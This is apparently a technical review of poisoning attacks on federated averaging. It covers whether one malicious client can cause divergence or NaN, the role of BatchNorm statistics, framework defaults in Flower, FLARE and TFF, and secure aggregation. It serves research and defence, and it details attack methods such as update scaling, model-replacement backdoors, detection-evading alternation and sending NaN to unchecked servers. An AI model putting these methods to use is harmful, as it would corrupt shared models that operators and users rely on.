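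With one attacker among 20 clients, the right-hand side is 9/19 and $z$ is slightly below zero, so an attacker following the rule would send almost exactly the honest mean. A single attacker would therefore have no reason to choose ALIE, and good results for averaging under ALIE are not evidence that averaging can withstand a single malicious client.

Full participation is another difference from many real systems. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sample ten of 40 clients per round in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*. A lone attacker would then take part in one round in four on average, with a tenth of the weight in each round it joins.

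### Single attackers with a chosen target

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty et al., 2018) reports the best-known experiments with exactly one attacker. One of ten clients was malicious, and it tried to make the shared model classify a particular image of a sandal as a sneaker rather than to ruin the model. The clients trained on IID Fashion-MNIST data, and the server took a weighted average of all ten updates in every round. The attacker could not see the other clients' updates. It trained on the sandal image with the wrong label and multiplied the resulting update by ten to cancel the effect of averaging.

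In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiment, the global model classified the attacker's chosen image, a sandal, as a sneaker with high confidence after three rounds. It still converged and performed well on the validation images. The attacker multiplied its update, which can make a model diverge, but the update was meant only to change how the model classified one image. Once the model misclassifies that image, the attacker has little left to change, so its update should shrink. Consistent with this, the distance between the malicious and honest updates fell from round to round. Under inner product manipulation, the malicious update can instead grow each round.

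The simple version of the attack was easy to detect. When Bhagoji and colleagues added only the malicious update to the global model, the resulting model was much less accurate on validation images than the real global model. They then had the attacker alternate between pursuing its target and keeping its update inconspicuous, which avoided detection in almost all rounds. Mislabelling the training data without boosting the update did not work, even when there were about as many false examples as in a client's whole dataset.

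Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, extended the idea with model replacement, in which the attacker multiplies its entire update so that the average becomes a model it has prepared. They reported that an attacker selected in a single round could immediately raise the global model's accuracy on the backdoor task to 100%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the multiplier is the number of participants divided by the server's learning rate. Clients usually know neither figure, so the attacker has to estimate the multiplier by trial.

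That multiplier assumes only one attacker. If four clients each apply it in full, the average moves four times as far as they intended, and their backdoor attack may accidentally ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues report that backdoor attacks with several settings to tune, including model replacement, can make training fail.

These experiments show that one client with realistically limited knowledge could move the average where it wanted. They do not show that it could cause divergence, since the model stayed finite because the attacker wanted it to work.

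### Damage that outlasts the attack

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FL-WBC*, observed that once an attack has polluted the global model, the effect remains in later rounds even if nobody attacks again. This appears to contradict Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, who expected the distortion from a one-off attack to fade within a few epochs.

The shape of the loss can reconcile the two. Near a minimum, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement in a given direction by $1 - \eta h$, where $h$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. With $\eta = 0.1$, the displacement shrinks a hundredfold in 44 steps if $h = 1$, but the same reduction takes about 46,000 steps if $h = 0.001$. In a flat direction, the displacement never shrinks. Sun and colleagues' defence has clients perturb the parameters in the directions where the damage persists.

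Moving the model in a flat direction hardly changes the loss on honest data. A backdoor fits this description well, because honest clients have no examples of the trigger and so no gradient that would remove it. An attack that lowers ordinary accuracy raises the honest clients' loss, which usually gives them a gradient that helps repair the damage. Lasting finite damage is therefore more likely after a backdoor attack than after a crude untargeted one. Exceptions occur when an attack leaves the model without useful gradients, for example by setting all its weights to zero, or makes biases so large that honest steps are lost to rounding.

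### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks use larger networks and more elaborate attacks, but the plain mean still fails under some attacks and not others. Zhang and colleagues tested it in their 2025 benchmark, FLPoison. The relevant results are for FedOpt, a variant of FedAvg in which the server multiplies the average update by its own learning rate. They set that rate to 1 and weighted clients equally, which makes the calculation the same as FedAvg's.

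On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and four attackers among 20 clients, undefended averaging reached 63.5% accuracy with IID data and 56.8% with non-IID data. Each figure is an average over eight model-poisoning attacks, so accuracy may have collapsed completely under one of them. If one attack reduced accuracy to 10% and the other seven left it at 71%, the average would also be about 63.5%. Finding the worst case requires the results for each attack.

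In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested undefended FedAvg on CIFAR-10 using an AlexNet and 50 clients, ten of them malicious. They averaged accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds. Without an attack, FedAvg reached 86.54%. Three of the eight attacks reduced this to exactly 10.00%, which suggests that the model always predicted the same class during those rounds. Under the other five, accuracy ranged from about 14% to 64%.

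In their MNIST experiment with 20% of the clients malicious, accuracy fell from 95.02% to 9.80% under the Fang attack, which moves parameters against the direction of honest training. That is again the share of zeros in the test set, so the model may have predicted 0 for every image, or its outputs may have become NaN. The MPAF attack, which adds fake clients to the system, left accuracy at 10.10%. This matches the 1,010 threes in the test set, which suggests that the model predicted 3 for every image and that its outputs were still finite. The Fang figures should be treated with some caution, because three of the other FedAvg experiments report an identical drop of 74.35 points for that attack.

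Mouri and colleagues' own attack is relevant to the single-client case because it requires no coordination. Each malicious client uses only its own data and the global models it has received. The client first trains honestly. In the stronger version, it then subtracts a vector of length $\mu$ that points in the same direction as its trained model, which pulls the weights towards zero. It estimates $\mu$ from how much the global model has changed between past rounds, so that the update does not stand out.

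A single client among 50 could run this attack unchanged, but it would shift the average by only $0.02\mu$ per round, compared with $0.2\mu$ for ten attackers. The three collapses on CIFAR-10 included both versions of this attack, but they do not show that one client could cause the same collapse within the same limit. It could produce a shift of the same size if it gave up the disguise and used ten times the length.

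The studies disagree about how much ALIE harms an average. In Mouri and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy by about five points on MNIST and 39 on CIFAR-10, where Li and colleagues had found a loss of only two points under FedAvg with IID data. Differences in the networks and the share of attackers may explain some of this gap, but local training may matter more. Mouri and colleagues describe a client that takes a single gradient step before uploading, which resembles Li and colleagues' FedSGD. Under FedSGD, the same attack reduced Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 accuracy with mean aggregation to 10.00%. Li and colleagues suggest that several local steps make honest updates more alike, which limits how far ALIE's malicious updates can deviate without standing out.

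The *Blades* experiments support this explanation from another direction. With 60 clients and CIFAR-10, the team compared ALIE's effect with and without momentum, a running average of past updates that smooths out noise. Either the server or the clients can apply it. The plain mean reached the following accuracies, in per cent:

| Malicious clients out of 60 | No momentum | Momentum on the server | Momentum on the clients |
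|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.05 | 88.46 | 89.51 |
| 9 | 82.89 | 80.72 | 88.18 |
| 12 | 73.50 | 59.92 | 85.88 |

Client momentum smooths each honest update before the attackers measure the spread, which leaves less room for their shift. Server momentum smooths the average only after the attackers have biased it, and a bias that points the same way every round survives the smoothing. Without momentum, the plain mean outperformed all four robust rules in the comparison at every number of attackers. ALIE's designers built it to evade such rules, and against a plain mean it gives up an attacker's one advantage, the freedom to send an update of any size.

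## Experiments that attack or change normalisation layers

A few experiments narrow down which parameters do the damage, which an attack on a whole upload cannot show. They either attack one part of a network that contains BatchNorm or run the same attacks on networks with and without it. They show that false running statistics alone can ruin a model's test accuracy, and that one client in 50 can make a ResNet-18 diverge by changing less than 0.5% of its parameters. None of them shows that a normalisation layer caused a NaN loss.

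### False BatchNorm statistics

Guerraoui and colleagues attacked only the running statistics. Ten clients trained a small image network with four BatchNorm layers on CIFAR-10, and three sent the server the opposite of their running means. The listed settings for these runs include "Robust-DSGD", which suggests that the server combined the gradients with a robust rule. If so, the server used a plain average only for the statistics in the undefended runs.

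The researchers divided the data in two very uneven ways. In one, each client drew 1% of its images from a common pool and the rest from a chunk sorted by label. In the other, each client held images of a single class. Ordinary BatchNorm stayed close to 10% accuracy in both cases. Federated BatchNorm, which reaches about 80% without an attack, climbed to nearly 70% and then got worse, especially when each client had only one class.

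The result for ordinary BatchNorm is less dramatic than it looks, because the model already performed poorly without an attack. It reached only 30% to 40% on the first split and about 17% on the second, where the attack lowered it by about seven points. The drop for Federated BatchNorm is better evidence of harm, since that model worked well until the attack.

Ordinary BatchNorm may still have learned under attack, although Guerraoui and colleagues describe it as "completely unable to learn". It does not use running means to compute gradients, so false ones could have left the weights as good as in the run without an attack, with all the damage in the stored means. Measuring test accuracy with batch statistics would settle the question.

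Flipping the sign of the mean did so much harm partly because the clients took only one training step per round. Suppose the true mean is $\mu$ for every client and the stored mean is $r$. After one step an honest client has $0.9r + 0.1\mu$. Three clients in ten send the opposite, so the server's average is 0.4 times that value, and over many rounds the stored mean settles where

$$r = 0.4\,(0.9r + 0.1\mu), \qquad r \approx 0.06\mu .$$

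The layer then subtracts almost nothing during evaluation. With one attacker among ten clients, the stored mean would be about 29% of its true value. With 50 local steps per round, as in many FedAvg experiments, each client's running mean returns almost to $\mu$ before the upload. The stored mean then settles at about 40% of its true value with three attackers and 80% with one. A single client that only flips the sign would therefore do much less harm in FedAvg than these experiments suggest. It could still reduce the stored mean to 6% by sending about −8.4 times the true value.

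Federated BatchNorm probably learned at first because it also trains with the stored statistics, so its weights can adapt to a false mean. But the false values affect every gradient, which may be why the accuracy later fell.

The researchers report a collapse in accuracy but do not mention NaN, and there is no arithmetic reason to expect it. A false mean shifts a layer's output by a finite amount and, in ordinary BatchNorm, does not change the variance. Even if the three attackers had also flipped the sign of the variances, the average would have been 0.4 times the honest value, which is still positive.

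### The harm BatchNorm does without an attacker

The low starting accuracy in those experiments comes from combining BatchNorm with non-IID data. In Guerraoui and colleagues' tests, ordinary BatchNorm performed about as well as the alternatives when the data was evenly mixed, but it lost about 40 points of accuracy when only 1% of each client's data came from the common pool.

They illustrate the cause with ten clients that each hold one class of points in a plane. The classes form clusters with a standard deviation of 1 around a circle of radius 10, so they are easy to tell apart. In training, each client subtracts the mean of its own points, which moves all ten classes to the centre of the circle, where they overlap. In evaluation, the layer instead subtracts the average of the clients' means. That average is zero, so the test points stay on the circle, far from the points the rest of the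 network trained on.

The averaged variance is wrong too. The variance within each class is 1, so the server's average is 1, but the variance of all the points together is 51 in each direction because the distances between the classes add 50. Federated BatchNorm includes the part that averaging leaves out, and it matched training on pooled data even when each client had only one class.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a ResNet-20 with BatchNorm reached 85% accuracy on IID data and 60% on non-IID data. In their own experiments, accuracy also fell when clients took just one step between averages, so drift between client models over many local steps can't fully explain the drop. They found that each client normalises with its own means and variances, and that both these statistics and the gradients passing backwards through them differ from those that pooled data would give. Correcting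 only the means and variances therefore doesn't guarantee convergence.

Changing the normalisation layer can also make training worse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FedAvg could not train the ResNet-20 effectively without BatchNorm. *Rethinking Normalization Methods in Federated Learning* (2022) compares batch, group, layer and instance normalisation, and no normalisation, under FedAvg with three architectures and 100 devices. It finds that layer normalisation works best. Wang and colleagues expect BatchNorm to beat layer and group normalisation in some applications, so the best choice probably depends on the task.

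These studies describe slow or biased training and poor accuracy, but no NaNs. The accuracy losses can still look like an attack, since a drop from 85% to 60% is larger than those caused by many of the attacks on plain averaging in the previous section. An operator who sees low but stable accuracy on non-IID data should suspect BatchNorm before a client. A negative running variance needs another explanation, such as a malicious upload or a software fault.

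### One client in 50 and a ResNet-18

Jin and colleagues attacked trained weights rather than changing the normalisation statistics directly. They used the attack described earlier, which reverses and enlarges a small part of an update while keeping the update's total length within a limit. In networks with BatchNorm, they changed weights that feed into BatchNorm layers near the output, because they had found these layers "extremely sensitive" to the attack. In networks without BatchNorm, they changed the ten biases of the last layer.

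All data were IID, and the server in the runs below took a plain mean. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. An asterisk marks runs that Jin and colleagues count as diverged, meaning the test loss exceeded 1,000 or became NaN.

| Malicious clients out of 50 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG11 with BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | Small network with BatchNorm, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.86 | 85.21 | 90.28 |
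| 1 | 12.96* | 85.04 | 90.27 |
| 2 | 10.00* | 31.84* | 90.39 |
| 5 | 10.00* | 10.70* | 87.47* |
| 10 | 16.41* | 10.34* | 61.85* |

The ResNet-18 result is direct evidence that a single malicious client can make undefended averaging diverge. It does not show that the loss became NaN, because the asterisk is used for both divergence and NaN losses. The accuracy of 12.96% suggests that at least some outputs were finite at measurement, since a model with only NaN outputs would normally score exactly 10% on CIFAR-10. The loss could still have become NaN later. The asterisk is unreliable evidence of what happened inside a model, since it appears beside an accuracy of 89.90% in a run with no attacker and a different aggregation rule.

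In each network, the attack does almost nothing until the number of attackers passes a threshold, after which training diverges. This may be because $M$ attackers among $K$ clients can reverse the average only with a factor above $K/M - 1$. With 50 clients, the factor must exceed 49 for one attacker, 24 for two, 9 for five and 4 for ten. Fewer attackers should therefore be needed in a network where the length limit allows a larger factor.

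In the earlier example, the limit allowed a factor of 447 when the length included BatchNorm's running statistics and 22 when it did not. Because 447 is far above 49 and 22 is well below it, including the statistics could decide whether one client succeeds. This is only a rough guide, since the example assumed a size for the part under attack.

Jin and colleagues also found that the attack on the ResNet-18 increased the norm of the targeted weights from 8.43 to 160.06, about 19-fold, and the norm of the running variances in the matching BatchNorm layer from 33.91 to 3,389.15, or 100-fold. Variance grows with the square of the weights, so enlarging all the weights 19-fold would have raised it about 360-fold, but the attack changed only part of each layer, and running variances lag behind the current ones.

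These measurements support the first step in Jin and colleagues' account of a self-reinforcing attack, which is that larger weights raise the running variance. They do not show that the high variance made the model diverge. A large running variance shrinks activations during evaluation, which by itself makes overflow less likely. The larger weights might have caused the divergence directly, and the high variance might have been only a side effect of their growth.

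Jin and colleagues attribute the ResNet-18's low threshold to its larger number of BatchNorm layers. The ResNet-18 also has far more parameters than the small network and a different architecture from both of the others, so the comparison cannot separate these causes. The apparent safety of the other two networks against one attacker also depends on the limit on update length, because an attacker that ignored the limit could set the average in any of the three.

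### The same attacks with and without BatchNorm

Jin and colleagues' two VGG11 networks allow a closer comparison. VGG11 is a standard image network that exists with and without BatchNorm, and they trained both versions on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. Ten of the 50 clients were malicious. Besides their own attack, the researchers ran five others, including Min-Max and Min-Sum, which push an update as far out as they can while keeping its distances to the other updates within the range of honest ones. These are the accuracies under a plain mean, in per cent:

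| Attack | VGG11 with BatchNorm | Loss from attack | VGG11 without BatchNorm | Loss from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.21 | | 80.44 | |
| Label flipping | 81.45 | 3.76 | 76.59 | 3.85 |
| Inner product manipulation, $\epsilon = 0.5$ | 82.26 | 2.95 | 75.32 | 5.12 |
| ALIE | 83.10 | 2.11 | 77.89 | 2.55 |
| Min-Max | 75.91 | 9.30 | 63.84 | 16.60 |
| Min-Sum | 78.50 | 6.71 | 68.10 | 12.34 |
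| Jin and colleagues' attack | 10.34* | 74.87 | 47.45* | 32.99 |

The version with BatchNorm lost less accuracy under all five of the older attacks. The difference was six to seven points for Min-Max and Min-Sum, but under half a point for label flipping and ALIE, which could easily be chance. BatchNorm therefore does not make averaging more fragile under every attack. In these runs, it seems to have helped when the malicious updates were modest.

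The last row is the only one that reverses the pattern, and the only one in which the attack differs between the two networks. In the network with BatchNorm, the malicious clients changed convolutional weights deep in the network, while in the one without it they changed ten output biases, which have much smaller updates. The larger collapse could come from BatchNorm, from the choice of parameters or from the larger factor that the length rule allowed. The version without BatchNorm also diverged, as did AlexNet, which has no normalisation layers either, so BatchNorm is not necessary for divergence.

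The accuracy of the third network without BatchNorm, a small Fashion-MNIST model, fell only from 84.79% to 81.04%, and the network did not diverge. Jin and colleagues say this is "because there is no batch normalisation layer in the model" and because the model is smaller, which kept their factor within 10. But the results for AlexNet and the plain VGG11, which also lack BatchNorm, show that its absence is not a sufficient explanation.

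Even for the five older attacks, the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Updates from the BatchNorm network include running statistics, which may change how far Min-Max and Min-Sum can move the trained weights. Jin and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. None of the five attacks made either network diverge under a plain mean, so the comparison provides little evidence about NaN losses.

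### What traces in normalisation layers reveal

Two defences find malicious clients by examining their normalisation layers. This is indirect evidence that malicious training changes these layers, but neither defence tests whether the changes damage the model.

*On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) describes a backdoor that uses images unrelated to the model's task. In the main experiment, four of 20 clients trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on data that was 30% handwritten digits, all with the same false label. These clients also kept their weights close to those of an honestly trained model to avoid detection. The paper's defence, BNGuard, takes the running means and variances of each client's first BatchNorm layer, reduces them to four numbers and uses these to sort the clients into two groups. The server then averages only the updates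 from the larger group.

Across three tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, BNGuard kept 99.23% of honest updates and let through 1.50% of malicious ones using statistics from the first BatchNorm layer. When it used the last BatchNorm layer instead, it let through 54.92% of malicious updates. The first layer is closest to the images, so the differences that expose malicious updates seem to come mainly from the malicious clients' unusual training data.

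With undefended FedAvg, the server averaged the abnormal running statistics into the global model, and the model did not collapse. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 91.80%, against 91.93% without an attack, although it gave 99.03% of the digits the false label. Abnormal statistics in an upload are therefore a sign that a client trained on unusual data, but they do not by themselves imply that the global model is about to fail.

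In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of malicious clients in language models, whose normalisation layers have no running statistics. Their server compares each client's changes to the learned scales, and to the learned shifts where the layer has them, with the latest changes from other clients. It then drops the updates that deviate most. In the tests, the server sampled 20 of 200 clients per round. Malicious clients replaced the correct next or missing word fragments in their training data with random ones.

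With up to 40% of the clients malicious, the perplexity of a GPT-style model rose by 2.82% under FedLNS and by 27.97% under FedAvg. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the rise under FedAvg corresponds to an increase of about 0.25 in the loss, which is clear damage but far too small to indicate divergence. However, Li, Park and colleagues report results from the saved model with the lowest test loss in each run, so the reported perplexity would not show whether a run diverged after that point.

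Both defences drop a suspicious client's whole update, so any improvement in the global model could come from removing the normalisation values, the other weights, or both. An experimenter could separate these causes by replacing only the malicious client's normalisation values with honest ones, and then putting its normalisation values into an otherwise honest update. If only the update with the malicious client's other weights caused damage, the trace in the normalisation layers would be a symptom of the attack rather than the cause of the damage.

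Whether an attack leaves a detectable trace also depends on how the attacker behaves. The malicious clients in these experiments train their models, which changes the normalisation layers. A client that edits its upload directly can send honest-looking values in those layers and false ones in the others. Li, Park and colleagues exclude attackers that deliberately imitate honest normalisation changes.

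### Published explanations of NaN

Jin and colleagues come closest to attributing NaN in federated averaging under attack to normalisation layers. They argue that a growing running variance strengthens the attack until "the model training diverges", and their definition of divergence includes NaN. One malicious client was enough to produce the ResNet-18 result. But the link to BatchNorm is an interpretation supported by measurements of parameter sizes, which they did not test by removing the layers or the statistics while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. They also do not separate runs that ended in NaN from those with a large finite loss.

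Guerraoui and colleagues isolate the normalisation statistics and conclude that a simple sign flip "suffices to completely destroy the learning". They test the cause of a collapse in accuracy with three malicious clients out of ten, and do not report NaN values.

Zhang and colleagues offer no support for the idea in their much larger benchmark. They attribute failures in some of the defended runs to "non-adaptive hyper-parameters", settings that do not carry over from one dataset or algorithm to another, and do not mention normalisation as a cause. Their results also cannot isolate the effect of normalisation, because they used LeNet-5 for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, so the network, the dataset and the presence of BatchNorm all change together.

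More direct reports may exist in code repositories, where developers are more likely than researchers to record a failed run. Such a report would count as evidence only if it identified the first non-finite value, because the first NaN a developer notices often comes from BatchNorm, while the overflow that caused it may have started in the previous layer.

### A comparison that would decide

None of these studies compares otherwise identical networks with and without normalisation under the same attack, by one client on the same weights, and records when NaN appears. Such an experiment would take fairly little compute. VGG11 would suit it because, unlike the ResNet-20 in Wang and colleagues' tests, it trains reasonably well with or without normalisation. Adding a version with group normalisation would separate any effect of normalising activations from any effect of storing statistics. Each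 version would first need a learning rate at which it trains stably without an attacker, on IID and non-IID data.

One of, say, 20 clients would then attack the convolutional weights that all the versions share. The BatchNorm version needs two further runs, one in which the client falsifies only the running statistics and one in which it falsifies both. The outcomes would separate the explanations:

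- If false statistics alone produce NaN in evaluation while the training loss stays normal, the stored statistics are the cause.
- If changing only the weights produces NaN at about the same attack strength in every version, normalisation makes little difference.
- If the BatchNorm version fails at a lower strength than the group-normalisation version, and resetting its running statistics repairs it, stored statistics make the network more fragile even when the attacker changes only weights.
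- If both normalised versions survive attacks that break the plain one, normalisation protects the network.

The experimenter would have to increase the attack strength in small steps, because a single strength might lie above or below every threshold. Strength would also have to be measured both as a multiplier and as the length of the update, because the same multiplier gives updates of different lengths in different networks, especially if the length includes running statistics. Jin and colleagues' results depend heavily on how strength is defined.

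In every round, the experimenter should record the largest value in each layer and the first layer to produce Inf or NaN. They should also compute the loss twice, once with the stored statistics and once with batch statistics on a copy of the model. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show how much the thresholds vary.

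## How exposed systems in use are

Two papers co-written by Amir Houmansadr reach different conclusions about whether one client could do this kind of damage to a system with millions of users. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) say that a single malicious client can destroy the global model by sending very large updates, and that averaging is the only aggregation rule applications use in practice. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) agree that applications rely on averaging, but conclude that it is "highly robust" when attackers are as rare as they expect in production. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the 2022 experiments mostly measure how long training lasts before the server picks an attacker.

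### The case that production systems are safe

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that earlier studies assumed too many attackers, often a fifth or more of all clients. Google's Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them, which would cost over $6 billion at the paper's price of about $25 per phone. Based on surveys and discussions among specialists, the researchers consider at most 0.1% of clients realistic for an attacker who can only falsify training data, and 0.01% for one who controls what the device uploads. They assume that the company running the system keeps out fake accounts.

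A single attacker needs only one $25 phone and the skill to alter the app's training code. Cost therefore makes large groups of attackers unlikely but does not rule out a single one.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase). These are the accuracies they report for plain averaging, in per cent:

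| Dataset | Clients | Sampled per round | Rounds | No attack | 0.1% falsify data | 0.01% falsify updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The figures are not entirely consistent, because another passage gives the loss from falsified updates on FEMNIST as about two points instead of ten. The smallest share is also hard to interpret, because 0.01% of the 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10 is a tenth of a client. A single attacker would be 0.1% of clients, ten times the share in the last column.

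In the attack on plain averaging, the malicious client trained the model to increase its loss, then multiplied the update by an arbitrarily large constant such as $10^{20}$. An update entry of 0.001, scaled this way and averaged over 50 clients, becomes about $2 \times 10^{15}$ in the global model, and three layers of such weights are enough to exceed the float32 limit. Some of these runs therefore probably ended in NaN, but Shejwalkar and colleagues report only accuracy and never mention NaN or Inf. They did not test a client that sends non-finite values directly. Their attacks on robust aggregation rules were more limited because each had to get past the rule.

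Averaging scored well despite this attack because the researchers reported the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that reached 80% in round 300 and became useless in round 301 would count as 80%. They acknowledge that once the server selects even one client that falsifies its update, the attack "prevents any further learning". If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server samples 50 per round, it will first select one after 200 rounds on average, and about 92% of 500-round runs would include at least one. To get the accuracy in the table, an operator would have to save the model before the attack and have reliable test results to recognise it as the best one.

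The chance that a round includes an attacker also rises with the number of clients sampled. Shejwalkar and colleagues sampled 25 or 50 per round, but production systems may use up to 5,000. With the same 0.01% share of malicious clients, the chance is 0.5% for a round of 50 and 39% for a round of 5,000. At 5,000 clients per round, an attacker could destroy the model within the first few rounds.

For federations of companies or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only falsified data, which had a negligible effect on averaging with 50 participants. They dismissed falsified updates without testing them, arguing that breaking into a bank and staying there is difficult, and that a bank that attacked its partners would risk breach of contract and criminal liability. These are good reasons to expect few deliberate attacks, but an attacker sending a NaN update needs only one round of access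 if the server does not check for it, and a contract does not prevent software faults.

Fake clients may find it easier to join federated training in smaller apps. Mozaffari and colleagues distinguish compromised clients, which are real devices under an attacker's control, from fake ones, which an attacker can run in Android emulators on a single machine. They accept that Gboard and Siri can keep out large numbers of fake clients, but consider apps built on third-party code more vulnerable. If the server takes a plain average, a single fake client could corrupt the global model by sending NaN, which requires no training data.

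Later research has not settled on the smaller shares of malicious clients. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences and criticised unrealistic test conditions, but kept 20% malicious clients as its standard so that results would be comparable with earlier work.

### How often the server selects one attacker

If a server samples $n$ of $N$ clients at random each round, one particular client takes part in a fraction $n/N$ of the rounds. The chance that it takes part at least once in $T$ rounds is

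$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^T .$$

| System with one attacker | Clients | Sampled per round | Average interval between selections | Chance of selection within 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hospitals | 10 | 10 | Every round | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 test above | 1,000 | 25 | 40 rounds | Over 99.99% |
| Purchase test above | 5,000 | 25 | 200 rounds | 92% |
| FEMNIST test above | 34,000 | 50 | 680 rounds | 52% |
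| A million phones | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 rounds | 39% |
| A billion phones | 1,000,000,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 rounds | 0.25% |

A lone attacker among a billion phones would probably never take part in a given training run. Among a million phones, it has a 63% chance of taking part at least once in 1,000 rounds.

These odds assume that every client is equally likely to take part. In Google's 2019 system design, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, the server selects 30% more clients than it needs and waits only until enough have replied. A malicious client has no training to do, so it can reply immediately and be certain of being included. If the server selects 1,300 of a million phones to get 1,000 replies, the attacker takes part about once in 769 rounds. The server also selects only from clients that are eligible at the time, so an attacker's phone that was always eligible would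 compete with fewer phones than the total number of installations.

### What the frameworks do by default

Flower and NVIDIA FLARE leave it to the developer to reject non-finite values, while TensorFlow Federated (TFF) checks the combined update by default.

| Framework | Default check for NaN and Inf | Weight in the average | BatchNorm buffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower 1.21 (2025) | None in the FedAvg strategy | The client's reported example count | Included if the client sends its whole `state_dict` |
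| NVIDIA FLARE 2.8.0 (June 2026) | None | The client's reported number of training steps, or 1 if it reports none | Included if the client sends them |
| TFF 0.87.0 (September 2024) | Rejects a combined update with any non-finite value | Set by the client-weighting option | Left out in early code |

In Flower's default settings, every connected client trains in every round, so an attacker would have the same odds as in the hospital example. Flower Labs' documentation for version 1.32, from June 2026, still lists only format errors as reasons to stop aggregation. Developers can choose a more robust aggregation rule instead. *Federated Poisoning Lab with Flower (Quickstart Example)*, by mohammad, provides a small demonstration in which one client flips the sign of its updates and the user can compare FedAvg with a trimmed mean and Krum.

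NVFlare rejects a client's result if it contains no parameters. An exception during averaging triggers an error routine, but a NaN normally does not, so the round appears to succeed. The averaging code has an option to exclude parameters whose names match a pattern. A developer could use it to leave out BatchNorm's running statistics, but the code excludes nothing by default.

TFF's default test, described in TensorFlow's *tff.learning.templates.reject_non_finite_update*, also records whether the server rejected the update, so an operator can see when this happens. How much the test helps depends on how often the server samples the malicious client. If one phone in a million always sends NaN, the server loses about one round in 1,000, but one hospital in ten doing the same would stop training altogether. In both cases, the test would still accept a finite update of $10^{20}$.

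BatchNorm is less exposed in TFF, at least in its early code. In *federated sgd test*, a test file from that period, clients return changes only to trainable variables, which exclude running statistics. Each client also reports whether its update is non-finite. This can reveal a fault in an honest client, but a malicious client can misreport it.

TFF offers stronger protection as an option. TensorFlow's *tff.learning.robust_aggregator* replaces extremely large updates with zero and shortens moderately large ones, and the documentation presents the zeroing as protection against data corruption. The settings in TensorFlow's *Tuning recommended aggregations for learning* start with a threshold of 21 for the largest entry in an update. After that, the threshold follows an estimate of the value that 98% of clients stay below. This works best with many clients. In a group of ten, one faulty client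 is 10% of the total, so it gradually pulls the threshold up if it keeps sending huge values. The zeroing happens on the clients, before averaging, so an attacker who has altered the client's software might skip it.

### NaN from honest clients

Honest clients can also cause this failure, and the risk grows with the number of clients in a round. If each phone has a one-in-1,000 chance of returning NaN because of bad data, overflow or a software fault, a round of 1,000 phones has a 63% chance of including at least one NaN. A round of ten hospitals with the same fault rate has a 1% chance. Large rounds carry this risk even when the pool is so large that the server is unlikely to pick one particular attacker. A server that discarded every round with NaN in the total would lose most of its 1,000-phone rounds, so it needs to find faults before it combines the updates.

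The public reports come from developers' experiments. *"evaluate_fn" appearance of test results nan issues* (CHENxx23, 2024) describes a Flower run with 30 clients, three of which trained in the first round. Flower logged "3 results and 0 failures", but the loss on the server's test data was 0.742 before training and NaN after that round. The clients' own evaluation also gave NaN. CHENxx23 did not mention an attacker, and nobody in the thread established the cause. Bad buffers are one possibility, because the code loaded every entry of the `state_dict`. Bad data and diverging training are others.

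BatchNorm's buffers can also break federated training without producing NaN. *Problem with BatchNormalization more precise with num_batches_tracked*, a post by matt08 on Flower's forum, reports that a model worked outside Flower and with a single server round, but failed when training continued for more rounds. The stored count of batches had come back empty. A server could detect this kind of fault by comparing shapes, because the fault is in the buffer's format.

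A training run can fail after many normal rounds. In *Mixed precision training with nn.SyncBatchNorm return NaN for running_var*, a PyTorch user found NaN running variances after more than 70 passes through the data and traced them to the size of the values entering the layer. The run was not federated, but a server that averaged these buffers would pass the NaN on to every client.

None of these cases involves a deployed product. Companies have little reason to publish failed training runs, so the lack of public incidents is weak evidence about how often such failures happen.

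### Secure aggregation hides the bad update

Individual updates can reveal information about a client's data, so some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum. TensorFlow's *tff.learning.secure_aggregator* describes TFF's version and refers to a 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues. In that protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, then one client adds it to its value and the other subtracts it.

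Suppose three clients hold 5, 7 and 3, and all arithmetic wraps round at 100. The first two clients share the number 40, the first and third share 25, and the second and third share 90.

1. The first client sends 5 + 40 + 25 = 70.
2. The second sends 7 − 40 + 90 = 57.
3. The third sends 3 − 25 − 90 = −112, which wraps round to 88.
4. The server adds 70, 57 and 88 to get 215, which wraps round to 15, the sum of 5, 7 and 3.

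The random numbers cancel in the sum, but each message looks random. The server therefore can't test one client's update for NaN, measure its length or take a median. If the sum is bad, the server can't identify the client that caused it. It could repeat the sum, leaving out a different client each time, but subtracting the results would reveal each client's update, which the protocol is meant to prevent.

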